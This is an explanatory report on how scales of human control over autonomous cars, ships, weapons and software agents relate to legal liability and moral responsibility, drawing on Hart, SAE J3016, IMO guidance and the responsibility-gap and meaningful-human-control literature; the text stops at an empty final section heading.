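# Levels of Human Control over Autonomous Systems and the Allocation of Legal Responsibility

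## What control, duty and liability mean

An autonomous system is a machine or program that carries out a task without a person directing each action. Examples include cars that steer and brake themselves on motorways, crewless ships, some weapons, and software agents that write and run code. People still have a role in most of these systems, such as watching the system, approving its choices or standing ready to take over. Engineers, regulators and armed forces have created scales that grade how a person and a system share the work, and each grade is a level of control.

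Laws and company policies use these grades, or similar ideas, to decide who answers for harm a system has already done and who must keep it supervised, stoppable or within set limits from now on. People use "responsible" in both cases, and in a few others. Gardner (2008), in *Hart and Feinberg on Responsibility*, complains that philosophers still switch between senses of the word as their argument requires, decades after others distinguished those senses.

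Autonomous systems make the switching riskier, because people often hand a task to software to get more control over the result. *Responsibility beyond Control* (van de Poel and Sand, 2023) reports a paradox that the philosopher Ezio Di Nucci finds in this: people cede control of the car to control traffic safety better. The person in the driving seat may then be safer on average but have fewer means of preventing a particular crash.

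### Responsibility before and after the event

In the 1960s, the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart distinguished four senses of "responsible" with a story about a drunken sea captain, which Karin Boxer's chapter in Pulman's collection *Hart on Responsibility* analyses phrase by phrase. As captain, the man was responsible for the safety of everyone aboard. Hart calls this role-responsibility, which covers the duties that come with a position or an agreed task. The captain was drunk every night of his final voyage, the ship sank, and he was responsible for its loss, which is causal responsibility. He blamed the winter storms, which can also be causally responsible but cannot be legally liable. Doctors considered him responsible for his actions, meaning that he was sane, which Hart calls capacity-responsibility. The courts then found him responsible for his negligence and for the loss of life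 and property. This is liability-responsibility, which can be moral as well as legal.

Hart counted even informal arrangements as roles. If two friends on a climbing trip agree that one will look after the food and the other the maps, each has a role. A soldier ordered to pick up a single piece of litter has a duty, but hardly "a responsibility". Hart's best guess was that responsibilities are fairly complex duties that require care over an extended period. Keeping watch over a machine fits that description well.

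Role-responsibility is mostly forward-looking, while liability is backward-looking. Van de Poel, a philosopher of technology, and his co-author distinguish the two kinds of responsibility by the standpoint of the person asking. Backward-looking responsibility treats the event as having happened and beyond change, while forward-looking responsibility treats it as not having happened yet and consists of an obligation to see to it that some state of affairs comes about. The tense of a question does not reliably show which kind it concerns. A court may ask what a captain ought to have been doing last March, which is a forward-looking question because the court has to answer as though the wreck were still avoidable. An insurer may ask who would pay if a ship sank next year, which is a backward-looking question because it treats the imagined wreck as having already happened.

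In this account, "seeing to it" requires the responsible person to know at least one workable process that leads to the result, and to be able to monitor that process and intervene well enough to secure the result under normal circumstances. Van de Poel and Sand give the example of the director of a public transport company, who must hire qualified drivers, instruct them to drive safely, buy safe vehicles and have them inspected. If a storm or a terrorist attack then injures the passengers, the director may still have fulfilled the duty. Nobody could have stopped the storm, but that does not show that the duty was a mistake.

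The two directions usually connect through failure. *Artificial agents* (Veluwenkamp and Hindriks, 2024) says that once the time for meeting an obligation has passed, whoever bore it becomes a candidate for praise or blame. A candidate does not always deserve blame, since the transport director fulfilled the duty, and a person who broke a promise in order to rush to a sick parent has a justification. Blame also does not always require a duty assigned earlier, because everyone has some general duty not to harm others.

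Control can also come after responsibility. Van de Poel and Sand imagine a resident who worries about traffic in her neighbourhood but has no power to put in speed bumps. Others could not reasonably hold her to a duty to make the streets safe. She can still take on that responsibility, which gives her a reason to acquire the control she lacks, perhaps by running for the city council. Van de Poel and Sand agree that an institution may assign someone a legal or political task that is beyond the person's present control, but they think it becomes a moral responsibility only if the person accepts it.

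Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, distinguish culpability, which is being to blame for a wrong, from accountability, which is a duty to give one's reasons to other people or to a public body. A person can be asked for reasons before anyone knows whether he is to blame. Van de Poel and Sand give the example of someone who slaps a friend in mid-conversation. The friend may fairly ask why, because a reasonable suspicion that the slap was under control is enough to justify the question. If a seizure caused the slap, the person who struck the friend is not to blame. Van de Poel and Sand add that he might still owe help, such as calling a doctor. Philosophers disagree about whether someone can be liable in this way without being to blame. Hart held that a person is morally liable only for what he is also to blame for, while Tony Honoré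 thought that having caused the harm could sometimes be enough.

### Control on paper and control in practice

This report distinguishes formal control over a system from the ability to exercise that control. Formal control is what a rule, contract or job description gives a person, such as the right to override the system. Ability is whether the person has the skill, information and time to use it. The report also distinguishes direct from indirect control. Direct control is the power to command, approve, override or stop a system while it operates. Indirect control is influence over what the system does through its design, testing, settings, updates and limits of use.

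A hypothetical case from *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) illustrates both distinctions. An operator in a control room on shore is steering a crewless cargo vessel and sees that it is on course to hit another ship. Before the operator can act, the connection fails and the vessel switches to autonomous operation. Poor maintenance has left salt on its camera lenses, and in heavy rain its software cannot classify the obstacle in time. The collision kills several sailors on the other ship.

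The operator had formal control throughout but could not steer once the link dropped. Porter and colleagues conclude that the failure to send a command is not morally attributable to the operator, though they ask whether the operator could have raised an alarm some other way. The owner who neglected the cameras and the manufacturer who judged the collision-avoidance system fit for use both had indirect control over what happened, though neither was near the controls.

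Veluwenkamp and Hindriks call people in the second position "enablers", as distinct from operators. Enablers include designers, software engineers, manufacturers and regulators. On their account, a fully autonomous machine has enablers but no operators. They also explain how someone can be to blame without direct control at the moment of harm. A drunk person, for example, may be unable to help what he does but could have prevented it while he was still sober. Similarly, Hart's captain may have been in no state to save the ship by the time the storm came, but that does little to excuse him because he had been drinking every night.

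### The legal terms

Liability is the legal form of backward-looking responsibility. Porter and colleagues set out the main conditions for liability under the common law, which is the legal tradition of England and Wales, the United States, India and many other countries.

Civil liability mostly means paying compensation. In negligence, the claimant has to show that the defendant owed a duty of care, fell short of what a reasonable person doing the same job would have done, and so caused harm of a kind the duty covers. Under strict liability, the claimant does not have to show fault. Strict product liability makes a producer pay for harm caused by a defect in the product, even if the producer took every care. A claimant may also sue over a defective product in negligence. Vicarious liability makes one party, typically an employer, pay for a wrong committed by another, typically an employee.

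When a company is strictly liable for a defective product that hurts someone, the claimant must still trace the harm to the defect. Johnson uses this example in *Responsibility*, but she describes strict liability as applying to people with no causal connection to the event, which is too broad for this case. Her description is closer to vicarious liability, under which an employer can be liable without having contributed causally, as *What's my role?* (2024) notes.

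Criminal liability exposes a person or company to punishment. It normally requires a prohibited act and a guilty state of mind, meaning intention, recklessness or knowledge, although a high degree of negligence is enough for gross negligence manslaughter. Some regulatory offences have no mental element. Under British regulations on collisions at sea, for example, a shipowner commits an offence if the ship breaks the navigation rules, unless the owner took all reasonable precautions.

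Blame and compensation depend on different conditions, so one can be present without the other. *Mind the Gaps* (Burton, Habli and colleagues, 2019) therefore distinguishes a responsibility gap, where no person deserves the blame for a system's decision, from a liability gap, where the injured people bear the loss themselves.

### Three relations between duty and liability

A duty to maintain control is linked to a liability when breaching the duty gives rise to the liability. The owner of the crewless ship plausibly had a duty to keep the cameras in working order. If the owner let the salt build up and the collision resulted, the dead sailors' families may have a negligence claim. Porter and colleagues stress that identifying the duty-holder is only the first step. The families still have to prove breach, causation and scope.

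Duty and liability can each arise without the other. A manufacturer may have to pay compensation for a defective sensor even though it had no duty to supervise the voyage and took all reasonable care in the factory. An owner who sends the ship across an empty sea with dirty cameras breaches the duty, and a regulator may object, but nobody is hurt and there is no injury to compensate. Porter and colleagues list a legal duty as a necessary condition of liability. This describes negligence well but strict liability poorly, because the producer of a defective product can owe money without having fallen short of any standard of care.

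The third relation, conflation, is the mistake of treating control, ability, duty or liability as proof of another of the four without showing it separately. The mistake seems somewhat plausible because it resembles a sensible principle. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) draws on research into human control for the rule that responsibility should match a person's ability and authority to control an outcome. This rule is advice for whoever assigns responsibilities, not evidence that they followed it.

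### Four mistaken inferences

The most common mistake is probably to infer that a human is liable because a scale or manual describes them as "in charge" or "supervising". Such a label describes how work is divided. It does not establish that the person owed the victim a duty, breached it and caused the harm, or settle what the manufacturer owes. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026), which deals with people working alongside swarms of machines in emergencies, traces part of the problem to ethical frameworks that equate responsibility with control and assume an operator can always intervene with full awareness of the situation. Similarly, calling a system "fully autonomous" does not release anyone from responsibility. *Executive Judgement in AI-Mediated Decision-Making Environments* (2026) starts from the premise that giving a system a cognitive task does not by itself discharge the obligations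 of the human or institution behind it.

People also infer control from liability or blame, assuming that someone who had to pay, or whom everyone blames, must have been able to prevent the harm. In law, this inference fails because vicarious and strict liability can apply to people who could not have prevented the harm. Informal blame is no better as evidence of control. *Acceptance and Responsibility Attribution Toward Autonomous Ambulances Across Driving Conditions* (2026) reviews studies in which people blamed humans for crashes even where the automation shared control or limited the human's chance to intervene. In one of these studies, by Zhai and colleagues, people attributed less responsibility to humans as vehicle automation rose, partly because the humans seemed to have less control. Blame therefore follows perceived control to some extent, though some of it can persist at high levels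 of automation.

A person whose job is to stop a system may not be able to stop it. *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018) points out that assigning an operator a role does not specify what the operator's actions contribute to the outcome. For software agents, *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* proposes checking, before anything goes wrong, whether the person has the authority to halt the action, access to the relevant state of the system, tools to change that state, and enough time. If any of these is missing, the person's duty exceeds their control, and one remedy is to move the duty to someone who already has all four.

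The remaining inference is from accountability measures to control. A company keeps logs, replays and dashboards, names an officer to answer questions, and concludes that the system is under human control. These measures help people explain an event and may well improve the next design, but they do not show that anybody could have intervened in time to change the outcome. The inference is easy to miss because some of the same equipment can serve both purposes. A dashboard is part of direct control if someone watches it live and has a working stop button and enough time to press it, but it is only a record if people open it the following week.

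### A crash on the motorway

In an invented case, a car is steering itself along a motorway while the person in the driving seat looks away from the road. A fire engine has stopped in the lane ahead. The car does not stop, and it hits the fire engine and injures a firefighter. These facts do not establish the car's level of automation, what its maker had told the person in the seat, whether the car gave a warning, or how long the person would have had to respond to one.

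## Describing how much control a person has

Anyone deciding who is responsible for the fire-engine crash first needs to know who was steering, who was supposed to be watching the road, who could have braked, and during which seconds. Engineers have developed several scales that condense this information into a number or a short label. Many of these began as tools for designing or discussing machines, and lawmakers started using them later.

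### Ten levels and four functions

The best-known early scale comes from Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank, engineers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who studied remote-controlled underwater machines in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978). In its usual modern wording, the scale runs as follows:

1. The computer gives no help, and the person decides and does everything.
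2. The computer offers a full set of options.
3. It narrows the options to a few.
4. It suggests one option.
5. It carries out its suggestion if the person approves.
6. It gives the person a limited time to veto the action before going ahead.
7. It acts, and then always informs the person.
8. It acts, and informs the person only if asked.
9. It acts, and informs the person only if its own program selects that.
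10. It decides and does everything, and ignores the person.

The step from level 5 to level 6 is probably the most important for allocating responsibility. At level 5, the system does nothing unless the person acts, so a distracted supervisor only delays the work, whereas at level 6 the same distraction lets the action go ahead. Levels 7 to 9 differ only in what the person learns afterwards, which may help to explain an accident or prevent another.

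The scale gives a single number for a whole task. In *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (2000), Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens instead graded four functions of a task separately: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A collision-warning system, for example, gathers and analyses information automatically, but the driver decides whether to brake and presses the pedal. The system therefore scores high for automation on the first two functions and low on the last two, which a single number would not show.

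Parasuraman and his co-authors developed their model to help designers decide what to automate, not to determine who is liable. They asked designers to look first at the effects on people, such as workload, complacency and loss of skill, and then at the machine's reliability and the consequences of its errors.

### The driving levels

The standard reference for cars is *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), better known as J3016. It comes from SAE International, an association of engineers that publishes technical standards. It has six levels, based on how much of the driving a feature takes over for a sustained period.

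| Level | Who steers and sets the speed | Who watches the road | Who is the fallback | Conditions of use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Person | Person | Person | Not applicable |
| 1 | Person and system (the system does one of the two) | Person | Person | Limited |
| 2 | System | Person | Person | Limited |
| 3 | System | System | Person | Limited |
| 4 | System | System | System | Limited |
| 5 | System | System | System | Any road and weather a typical driver could manage |

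The fallback is whoever responds when something fails or when the car reaches the limits of the conditions its maker designed it for. The response can be to keep driving or to bring the car to a safe stop.

At Level 3, the person need not watch the road but must respond when the system issues a takeover request. They must also notice obvious faults that may trigger no request, such as a broken suspension part. At Level 4, the person is a passenger and may be asleep when the motorway ends, because the car will stop safely by itself. A Level 4 system may delay returning control, for instance until the car has left a tightly spaced convoy, whereas a Level 3 system must return it immediately. A person at Level 4 therefore has less to do and less direct control than one at Level 3.

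The April 2021 edition of SAE International's standard is still current, as the standard's document history listed nothing newer as of August 2026. But a revision is under way. *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems*, a project page from the German standards institute DIN, lists a planned successor to the joint international version, with work starting in August 2023.

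SAE International describes its levels as "descriptive and informative, rather than normative, and technical rather than legal", but it expects them to help lawmakers decide which vehicles a rule covers. It strongly discourages the everyday phrase "the driver has control", because "control" has different meanings in law, engineering and ordinary speech. Saying that a driver "does not have control" could wrongly suggest that the driver has lost all authority over the car.

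The levels describe the roles that the design calls for, regardless of what people actually do. Adaptive cruise control is Level 1, so a driver who ignores the road while using it is still the driver. No set of tests can conclusively establish a feature's level, so the manufacturer assigns the level based on what it intended to build. A Level 4 feature is still Level 4 when a company tests it on public roads with an employee at the wheel to supervise and intervene.

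Someone investigating a crash therefore cannot determine the level from the car's behaviour, and will need the maker's design documents and instructions to users. But if a court or an insurer gives weight to the level, the maker may have a financial reason to prefer a label that treats the person as the driver.

### Direct and indirect control in US policy

In *Regulating human control over autonomous systems*, Firlej and Taeihagh (2020) asked where the human part of the work is changing, rather than how autonomous a machine is. They read public US documents from 2012 to 2018, chiefly the Defense Department's 2012 directive on autonomous weapons, the Transportation Department's guidance on automated vehicles and a selection of state laws. The directive required weapons to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The transport guidance no longer assumed that a car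 would have a human driver.

Firlej and Taeihagh found two kinds of control in these documents, which they call direct and indirect. A person with direct control may be "in the loop", operating the machine continuously as an ordinary driver does, or "on the loop", able to override a machine that acts by itself. Remote control can take either form. Indirect control, or control by design, mostly consists of testing, verification and legal checks that make a system predictable. It also includes ethical guidance for crashes the system cannot avoid, though Firlej and Taeihagh found this part relatively undeveloped.

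The state laws show that a requirement for direct control may specify little. Illinois, Connecticut and Washington, D.C. required a licensed driver in the driver's seat who was ready to take over, but did not specify which tasks the driver had to perform or under what conditions. California allowed the driver's seat to be empty if remote operators monitored the car over a two-way link. Florida dropped its requirement for a driver in the vehicle. These rules are now at least eight years old, so the survey of them is probably more out of date than the typology based on it.

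The main advantage of Firlej and Taeihagh's classification over the numbered scales is that it covers work done far from the controls. It is less helpful for identifying who does that work, because "control by design" includes testing, which may fall to the manufacturer, a regulator or the fleet's owner. The classification also lists a data recorder among the requirements for indirect control, although a recorder mainly helps to explain a crash afterwards.

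### Ships and their masters

In 2021, the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, completed a review of its rules for crewless and partly crewless ships. The review used four degrees of autonomy. A degree one ship has some automated processes, but seafarers aboard operate it and can take over. A degree two ship also has seafarers aboard, but people elsewhere control it. A degree three ship is remotely controlled with nobody aboard. On a degree four ship, the operating system makes the decisions. The IMO noted that a ship could operate at more than one degree during a single voyage.

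The IMO has since been drafting a code for these ships. In 2023 a joint working group of IMO committees agreed that every autonomous ship should have a human master who is responsible for it, whatever its mode of operation or degree of autonomy. The master need not be aboard but should have the means to intervene when necessary. A ship would therefore still have a master at degree four, whereas under SAE International's levels the person in a car becomes a passenger at Level 4.

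This is role-responsibility in Hart's sense, and a court would have to decide separately whether the master is liable for a particular collision. Holding the title of master also does not guarantee the means to intervene. The shore operator in Porter and colleagues' cargo-ship case had the authority to steer until the end, but could not use it because the link had failed.

In December 2024, the IMO revised its timetable and planned to adopt a voluntary code in May 2026 and bring a mandatory version into force on 1 January 2032. On that schedule, the code itself cannot require an owner to appoint such a master before 2032, although individual countries may require this in their own law.

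### Grading the fire-engine crash

The hypothetical motorway crash shows how much grades can differ between scales. The example doesn't specify what the maker designed the feature to do, so the table below grades the car under three possible designs, assuming that the pedals and steering wheel worked.

| Scale | Designed as Level 2 | Designed as Level 3 | Designed as Level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sheridan and Verplank's ten levels | About 7 | About 7 | About 7 |
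| J3016 | The person is the driver | The person is on standby | The person is a passenger |
| Direct or indirect control | On the loop | On the loop | On the loop, if the car gives back control in time |

Sheridan and Verplank's scale gives the same result under all three designs. The car chose to keep going without the person's approval, which is level 7 if the dashboard showed what it was doing and level 8 or higher if it did not. Level 6 is also arguable, since the person could have braked at any moment before the impact. The scale suits separate decisions, such as whether to open a valve, better than a continuous activity like steering.

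A Level 2 car ranks low on J3016 but high on Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale because the two scales measure different things. The car does most of the work, which places it high on Sheridan and Verplank's scale, but the person must still watch for obstacles, so J3016 classifies them as the driver. Firlej and Taeihagh's typology also gives the person a supervisory role, but treats their power to override as a last resort.

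The J3016 level is the most useful of the three here, because it specifies whether the driver or the system has the task of responding to a stopped vehicle. At Level 2 the system can recognise only some obstacles, so the driver has to complete the work of detecting and responding to them. At Level 3 that work belongs to the system, and the person may look away unless the car has asked for help or has an obvious fault. Even so, a Level 2 label would not establish that the driver was liable or rule out the maker's liability.

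### What a level leaves out

A level does not measure a person's ability to exercise control. SAE International gives the example of a Level 3 user who has improperly fallen asleep and is still the designated fallback, although nobody can do the job at that moment. Firlej and Taeihagh compare a weapon that no one can override once it has begun selecting a target with one that allows a veto but leaves very little time for it. Only the second has a human on the loop, but if the time is too short for anyone to use the veto, people have no more control over that weapon in practice than over the first.

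J3016 defines its levels by the roles of the user, the driving automation system and the rest of the vehicle. This division leaves out designers, testers and maintenance staff, although the manufacturer decides each feature's level and proper use.

SAE International's standard only partly accounts for remote staff. A driverless vehicle is Level 3 if it depends on a remote person to take over, but can be Level 4 if remote staff only assist it. A car's Level 4 rating therefore doesn't show whether it had remote staff whose advice could have contributed to a crash.

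The level can also change during a journey, because J3016 applies it to whichever feature is switched on. The same car might have Level 1 cruise control, Level 2 motorway assistance, a Level 3 traffic-jam feature and Level 4 parking, and it is at Level 0 when its owner drives with all of them off. Calling a crashed car "a Level 3 car" can therefore mislead, because the traffic-jam feature may have been off at the time.

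Automatic emergency braking has no level of its own because it acts only for a moment, so even a Level 0 car could brake automatically for a stopped fire engine. An investigator could not tell from the motorway car's level whether it had emergency braking or whether the braking worked, though both would matter a great deal to the investigation.

Some of a machine's functions may be automatic while others are not. Firlej and Taeihagh note that a precision-guided munition moves and triggers by itself but does not choose its target, while a Samsung sentry gun finds targets with motion detectors but does not move or fire by itself. Calling both "partly autonomous" would hide the fact that people made different decisions in each case.

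A system's level also does not indicate how hard its driving task is. Airport shuttles on enclosed tracks have run at Level 4 for decades, while a Level 3 feature that works in mixed traffic and bad weather is much harder to engineer. SAE International therefore warns against treating a higher level as better or more sophisticated, and asks people to state the conditions of use along with the level.

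### One ladder or a record of each function

Many people read the levels as a ranking anyway. *A Taxonomic Odyssey* (Kim, Novakazi and colleagues, 2026) attributes much of the confusion to the single scale from 0 to 5, which combines what the system can do, and where, with what the person has to do. It cites a 2021 survey in which 92% of European consumers believed they could already buy a self-driving car, although no Level 3 car had yet reached the European market. Some manufacturers now advertise "Level 2+", although SAE International rules out fractional and qualified levels.

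Specialists also make mistakes about the levels. Kim and colleagues place lane-keeping assistance at Level 1, whereas J3016 excludes it because it intervenes only momentarily. Their main evidence is a single workshop with seven experts, so it cannot show how common such misunderstandings are. They also looked at owners' manuals for several Level 2 systems, including Tesla's Autopilot and Ford's BlueCruise, and found that the manuals used brand names instead of levels. A driver who has read such a manual may never have seen the level that a lawyer later relies on.

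The worst way to use a scale of automation levels is to infer liability directly from the level. Wan and Zhan (2021), in *The Controllability of Planning, Responsibility, and Security in Automatic Driving Technology*, come close to this. They think responsibility at Levels 0 to 2 is the same as in an ordinary car, responsibility at Level 4 is easy to settle, and only Level 3 poses a real problem. One of their solutions is to hold drivers responsible because they freely chose the car. But choosing a car does not give anyone the power to prevent a particular crash. And even at Level 2, a car's maker can be liable for a defective sensor.

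Scales of numbered levels still have advantages. A regulator can define the scope of a rule as "Level 3 and above", and engineers in different companies can discuss a feature without describing it from scratch. A level can also be assigned before anything has gone wrong. Kim and colleagues accept that a clearly better replacement is hard to design, and note that earlier research found no ideal names for Levels 2 to 4. They suggest a detailed classification for experts, with separate entries for the system's abilities, its conditions of use and the person's role, and a few plain driving modes for everyone else.

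Separate entries are sometimes combined because an office needs a single rating. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, 2026) scores AI agents on twelve dimensions, including autonomy, the actions an agent may take and whether people can undo them. It then combines the scores into three risk tiers, and a top score on any one dimension puts the agent in the highest tier. This prevents averaging from hiding a serious risk, but it also puts an unsupervised agent that can only read public documents in the same tier as one that can make irreversible payments. Anyone allocating responsibility between people would therefore need the twelve separate scores.

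A ladder therefore seems good enough to sort systems in advance, but deciding who is responsible for a particular crash requires a record of each function. For the fire-engine crash, the record would have separate entries for detecting the fire engine, choosing to brake, applying the brakes and calling the person's attention back to the road. Each entry would name who had the job and who was able to do it, with start and end times. Further entries would cover the people who designed and tested the feature and wrote its instructions, and any remote staff in contact with the car.

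Compiling such a record takes far more work than looking up a level, and the parties may dispute every part of it. Much of the timing data would have to come from the car's logs, which perhaps only the manufacturer can read.

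## Deciding when control is enough to ground responsibility

Even a complete record of who did what before the fire-engine crash would not settle how much control a person must have had to be fairly blamed. Much of the debate goes back to a 2004 article by Andreas Matthias, who thought that machines that keep learning after they leave the factory would produce responsibility gaps. These are harms that seem to call for blame although nobody fairly deserves it. Robert Sparrow made a similar case about autonomous weapons in 2007.

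### Testing the argument for a gap

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci and Veluwenkamp and Hindriks have each restated the argument. Combining their versions gives five steps:

1. A learning machine does something for which someone ought to take the blame.
2. People deserve blame for an outcome only if they controlled it and could have foreseen it.
3. Experience has changed the machine's behaviour, so none of the people who built or used it had that control or foresight.
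4. The machine cannot deserve blame itself.
5. Someone therefore ought to take the blame, but nobody can.

Matthias thought society had to either stop blaming people for what learning machines do or give up the machines. He thought society could not do without them, because simpler programs could not handle the same tasks. Sparrow concluded that armed forces should not deploy autonomous weapons.

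Step 1 is easy to accept too quickly. Sparrow supports it by arguing that a soldier who did what the weapon did would face a war-crimes charge. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks call such comparisons "the anthropomorphic mistake". In their view, today's machines can act but cannot respond to moral reasons, so a young child is a better comparison than a soldier, and nobody expects a toddler to take the blame. This comparison helps their case less than they suggest, because when a toddler causes harm, people tend to ask whether the parents were supervising. Still, some harms are nobody's fault. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci cite Simpson and Müller's point that bridges sometimes collapse even though everyone took reasonable precautions, and that society accepts this.

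Kiener's *AI and Responsibility* calls the two requirements in step 2 the control condition and the epistemic condition. Most philosophers accept some version of both, but step 2 does not specify when the person must have had control. Someone who settles an important matter by tossing a coin cannot foresee or control how it lands, but they know they are leaving the matter to chance and have to answer for the result. Step 2 is therefore plausible only if "control" includes the earlier decision to rely on an unpredictable process.

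Step 3 is the weakest of the five because failing to foresee exactly what a machine will do is different from failing to foresee that it might do something dangerous. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci argue that a car company manager who puts a vehicle on public roads knowing that its behaviour is too unpredictable is to blame for the result. They are less sure that the developers are to blame, because developers have less say in such decisions.

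They also doubt that learning is the main cause of the problem. A single automated car may involve its driver, the manufacturer, two software suppliers, other drivers whose data helped to train it, a standards agency, a traffic authority and a licensing body. Each may make a small mistake and have a good excuse, which also happens in large bureaucracies that use no AI. Some hard cases remain. *Responsibility Gaps* (Da Silva, 2024) gives the example of self-driving cars that make errors their developers could not reasonably have predicted, where there is no equivalent of a military commander to hold responsible.

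Step 4 seems safe for now. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* argues that future military robots could deserve blame even without the capacity to feel pain, but nobody has built such robots yet. Many philosophers, however, regard a company as an agent that can respond to moral reasons. If they are right, a carmaker might deserve blame even if each of its employees has an excuse.

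The argument therefore supports a much narrower conclusion than Matthias drew, namely that sometimes everyone involved takes reasonable care, the machine does something nobody could have expected, and nobody is to blame. Kiener rejects even talk of responsibility gaps and thinks AI leads to an "abundance" of responsibility.

### Tracking and tracing

One response is to specify the kind of control that would keep people responsible. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) tried to define precisely "meaningful human control", a phrase from the debate about autonomous weapons that campaigners wanted in a treaty. They started from John Fischer and Mark Ravizza's philosophical theory of when people control their own actions, which requires that a person's way of deciding respond to reasons and be the person's own. An agoraphobic man who knows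 he should go outside to help someone but cannot make himself do it fails the first requirement, and a victim of brainwashing fails the second.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat an autonomous system as part of the process by which people decide and act, and turn the two tests into conditions on that system. The first condition, tracking, requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people behind it and to the facts that bear on those reasons. The motorway car would have to register a stopped vehicle whenever one was in the lane, register none when the lane was clear, and brake when those people would have good reason to want it to.

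A good test record is not enough to show that a system responds to the right features of its surroundings. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe an image classifier that seemed to distinguish wolves from huskies but was relying on the snow in the background of most of the wolf photographs, so it would have mistaken a husky in the snow for a wolf. Similarly, a car might recognise fire engines only by their flashing lights, and nobody would notice until it failed to recognise one with its lights off.

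The reasons can come from people other than the driver. An automated car should follow the traffic rules set by public authorities, and perhaps some unwritten customs of the road, but not one driver's private interpretation of them. *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* (Calvert, 2025) describes a scale that engineers have used to map these reasons, from the driver's immediate intentions at the near end to society's values at the distant end. Road builders can also help, since a car that cannot deal safely with cyclists might still meet the tracking condition in a lane that cyclists cannot enter.

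The second condition, tracing, requires that someone involved in designing or using the system understand what it can do and what effects it may have, or at least be in a position to. The same person must also be in a position to understand that others may fairly hold them to account for it. The condition is not met if one person satisfies the first requirement and another satisfies the second. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven imagine programmers who know a weapon's limits but assume its use is the commanders' business, and commanders who accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon. On the motorway, the engineers might know that the car sometimes misses stopped vehicles and expect the driver to watch for them, while the driver accepts the duty to watch but believes the car detects everything.

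The person who satisfies the tracing condition may have no chance to intervene at the last moment. Pilots, for example, normally defer to a collision-avoidance system in a split-second emergency. Van den Hoven argued in earlier work that a pilot should check beforehand whether the aircraft's systems will let him do what he ought to do, and that a pilot who skips this check may be to blame if the systems later prevent him from avoiding a collision. The pilot has to rely on engineers, inspectors and mechanics for much of the check, so designers have a matching duty to make it feasible.

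Meaningful human control in this sense does not make a system safe or lawful. A commander may knowingly use a weapon that cannot comply with the laws of war, because it brings a military advantage. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven think that this case meets both conditions for such control, and that the commander is clearly to blame.

### A design requirement and a condition for blame

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven present tracking and tracing both as guidelines for designers and as conditions for people to remain responsible for what a system does. They stress that tracing requires people who are able and motivated to prevent accidents, so it is more than a way to find someone to blame.

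The link between the two uses is sound up to a point. Suppose a carmaker ensures that one of its engineers understands how the car handles stopped vehicles and knows she will have to answer for it. This puts her in a good position to prevent a crash. If she ignores a fault she knows about, she has the knowledge and opportunity that blame requires. Both uses require that she was able to do something about the fault.

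Treating a judgement about the system as a verdict on a person conflates the two. A system can meet both the tracking and tracing conditions and still crash without anyone being at fault, because tracking only has to be good enough across a range of situations, whereas blame concerns what a particular person did before a particular crash. Failing the conditions doesn't prove that everyone is innocent either. If nobody at the carmaker understood how the feature treated stopped vehicles, the system fails the tracing condition, but whoever approved it for sale without that understanding is a good candidate for blame.

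Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven also waver on whether a person must feel responsible for a system's actions. Their definition asks only that someone be in a position to understand that others may hold them to account. They later suggest that a weapon may fall outside meaningful human control if poorly trained commanders do not regard its actions as their own. Designers have good reason to care about that feeling, since commanders who lack it will probably be less careful. But making it a condition for blame would excuse people for being indifferent. It should be enough that the commander had a fair opportunity to understand that others might hold them to account.

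The definition of meaningful human control creates another difficulty. Veluwenkamp (2022), in *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, describes it as the right kind of control to avoid responsibility gaps. If the term means this, anyone who says a system is under meaningful human control has already asserted that somebody is responsible for it, and cannot use the description as evidence of that responsibility. Calvert reports a model that scores how much meaningful control each person involved with an automated car can exert. The scores may help engineers compare designs, but a court would still have to find out what each person did.

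### Four gaps, one of them in the future

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci think the debate has concentrated too much on blame. They distinguish four gaps:

| Gap | What is missing | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Someone who deserves blame for a wrong | A crash that was avoidable, but that no individual could predict or prevent |
| Moral accountability | People who can explain their actions to one another | A doctor who cannot explain an AI-assisted diagnosis to the patient |
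| Public accountability | Officials who can explain their decisions to the public | A government that relies on a private company's system to make decisions |
| Active responsibility | People who recognise their duty to prevent harm and are able and willing to fulfil it | Engineers who consider only the technical benefits of a product |

The first three are backward-looking and the fourth is forward-looking. The fourth has two forms. A technology manager may believe that reducing her product's harm to users is somebody else's job. Soldiers may know that they must use a new weapon lawfully, but lack the training to do so or the strength to resist pressure from their superiors.

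A remedy for one gap can leave the others open. Investigators may be able to explain an algorithm's behaviour months after a crash even if nobody could have predicted it. A no-fault fund could pay the injured firefighter quickly without identifying who was to blame or making any engineer more careful. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci add that a company that takes risks without causing provable harm pays nothing under a liability scheme, and that a rich company may hardly notice what it does pay.

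Calling the fourth problem a gap is slightly misleading, because the manager has a duty to her users whether or not she recognises it. The philosopher Fabio Tollon argues that there are no gaps in forward-looking moral obligation. He is answering the worry that a system which learns after release may escape its makers' influence, so that they can no longer have an obligation to steer it. Tollon replies that assessing a technology involves interpreting what it means for society as well as predicting its consequences, and makers can do that interpretation even when they cannot foresee every effect.

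This argument is persuasive for obligations that arise before release, such as testing a system, limiting where it can operate or deciding not to sell it. It is less persuasive for an obligation to correct a machine that nobody can correct any longer. In that case, the useful obligation was probably an earlier one, to keep the means of correcting or stopping the machine.

### Control gaps instead of responsibility gaps

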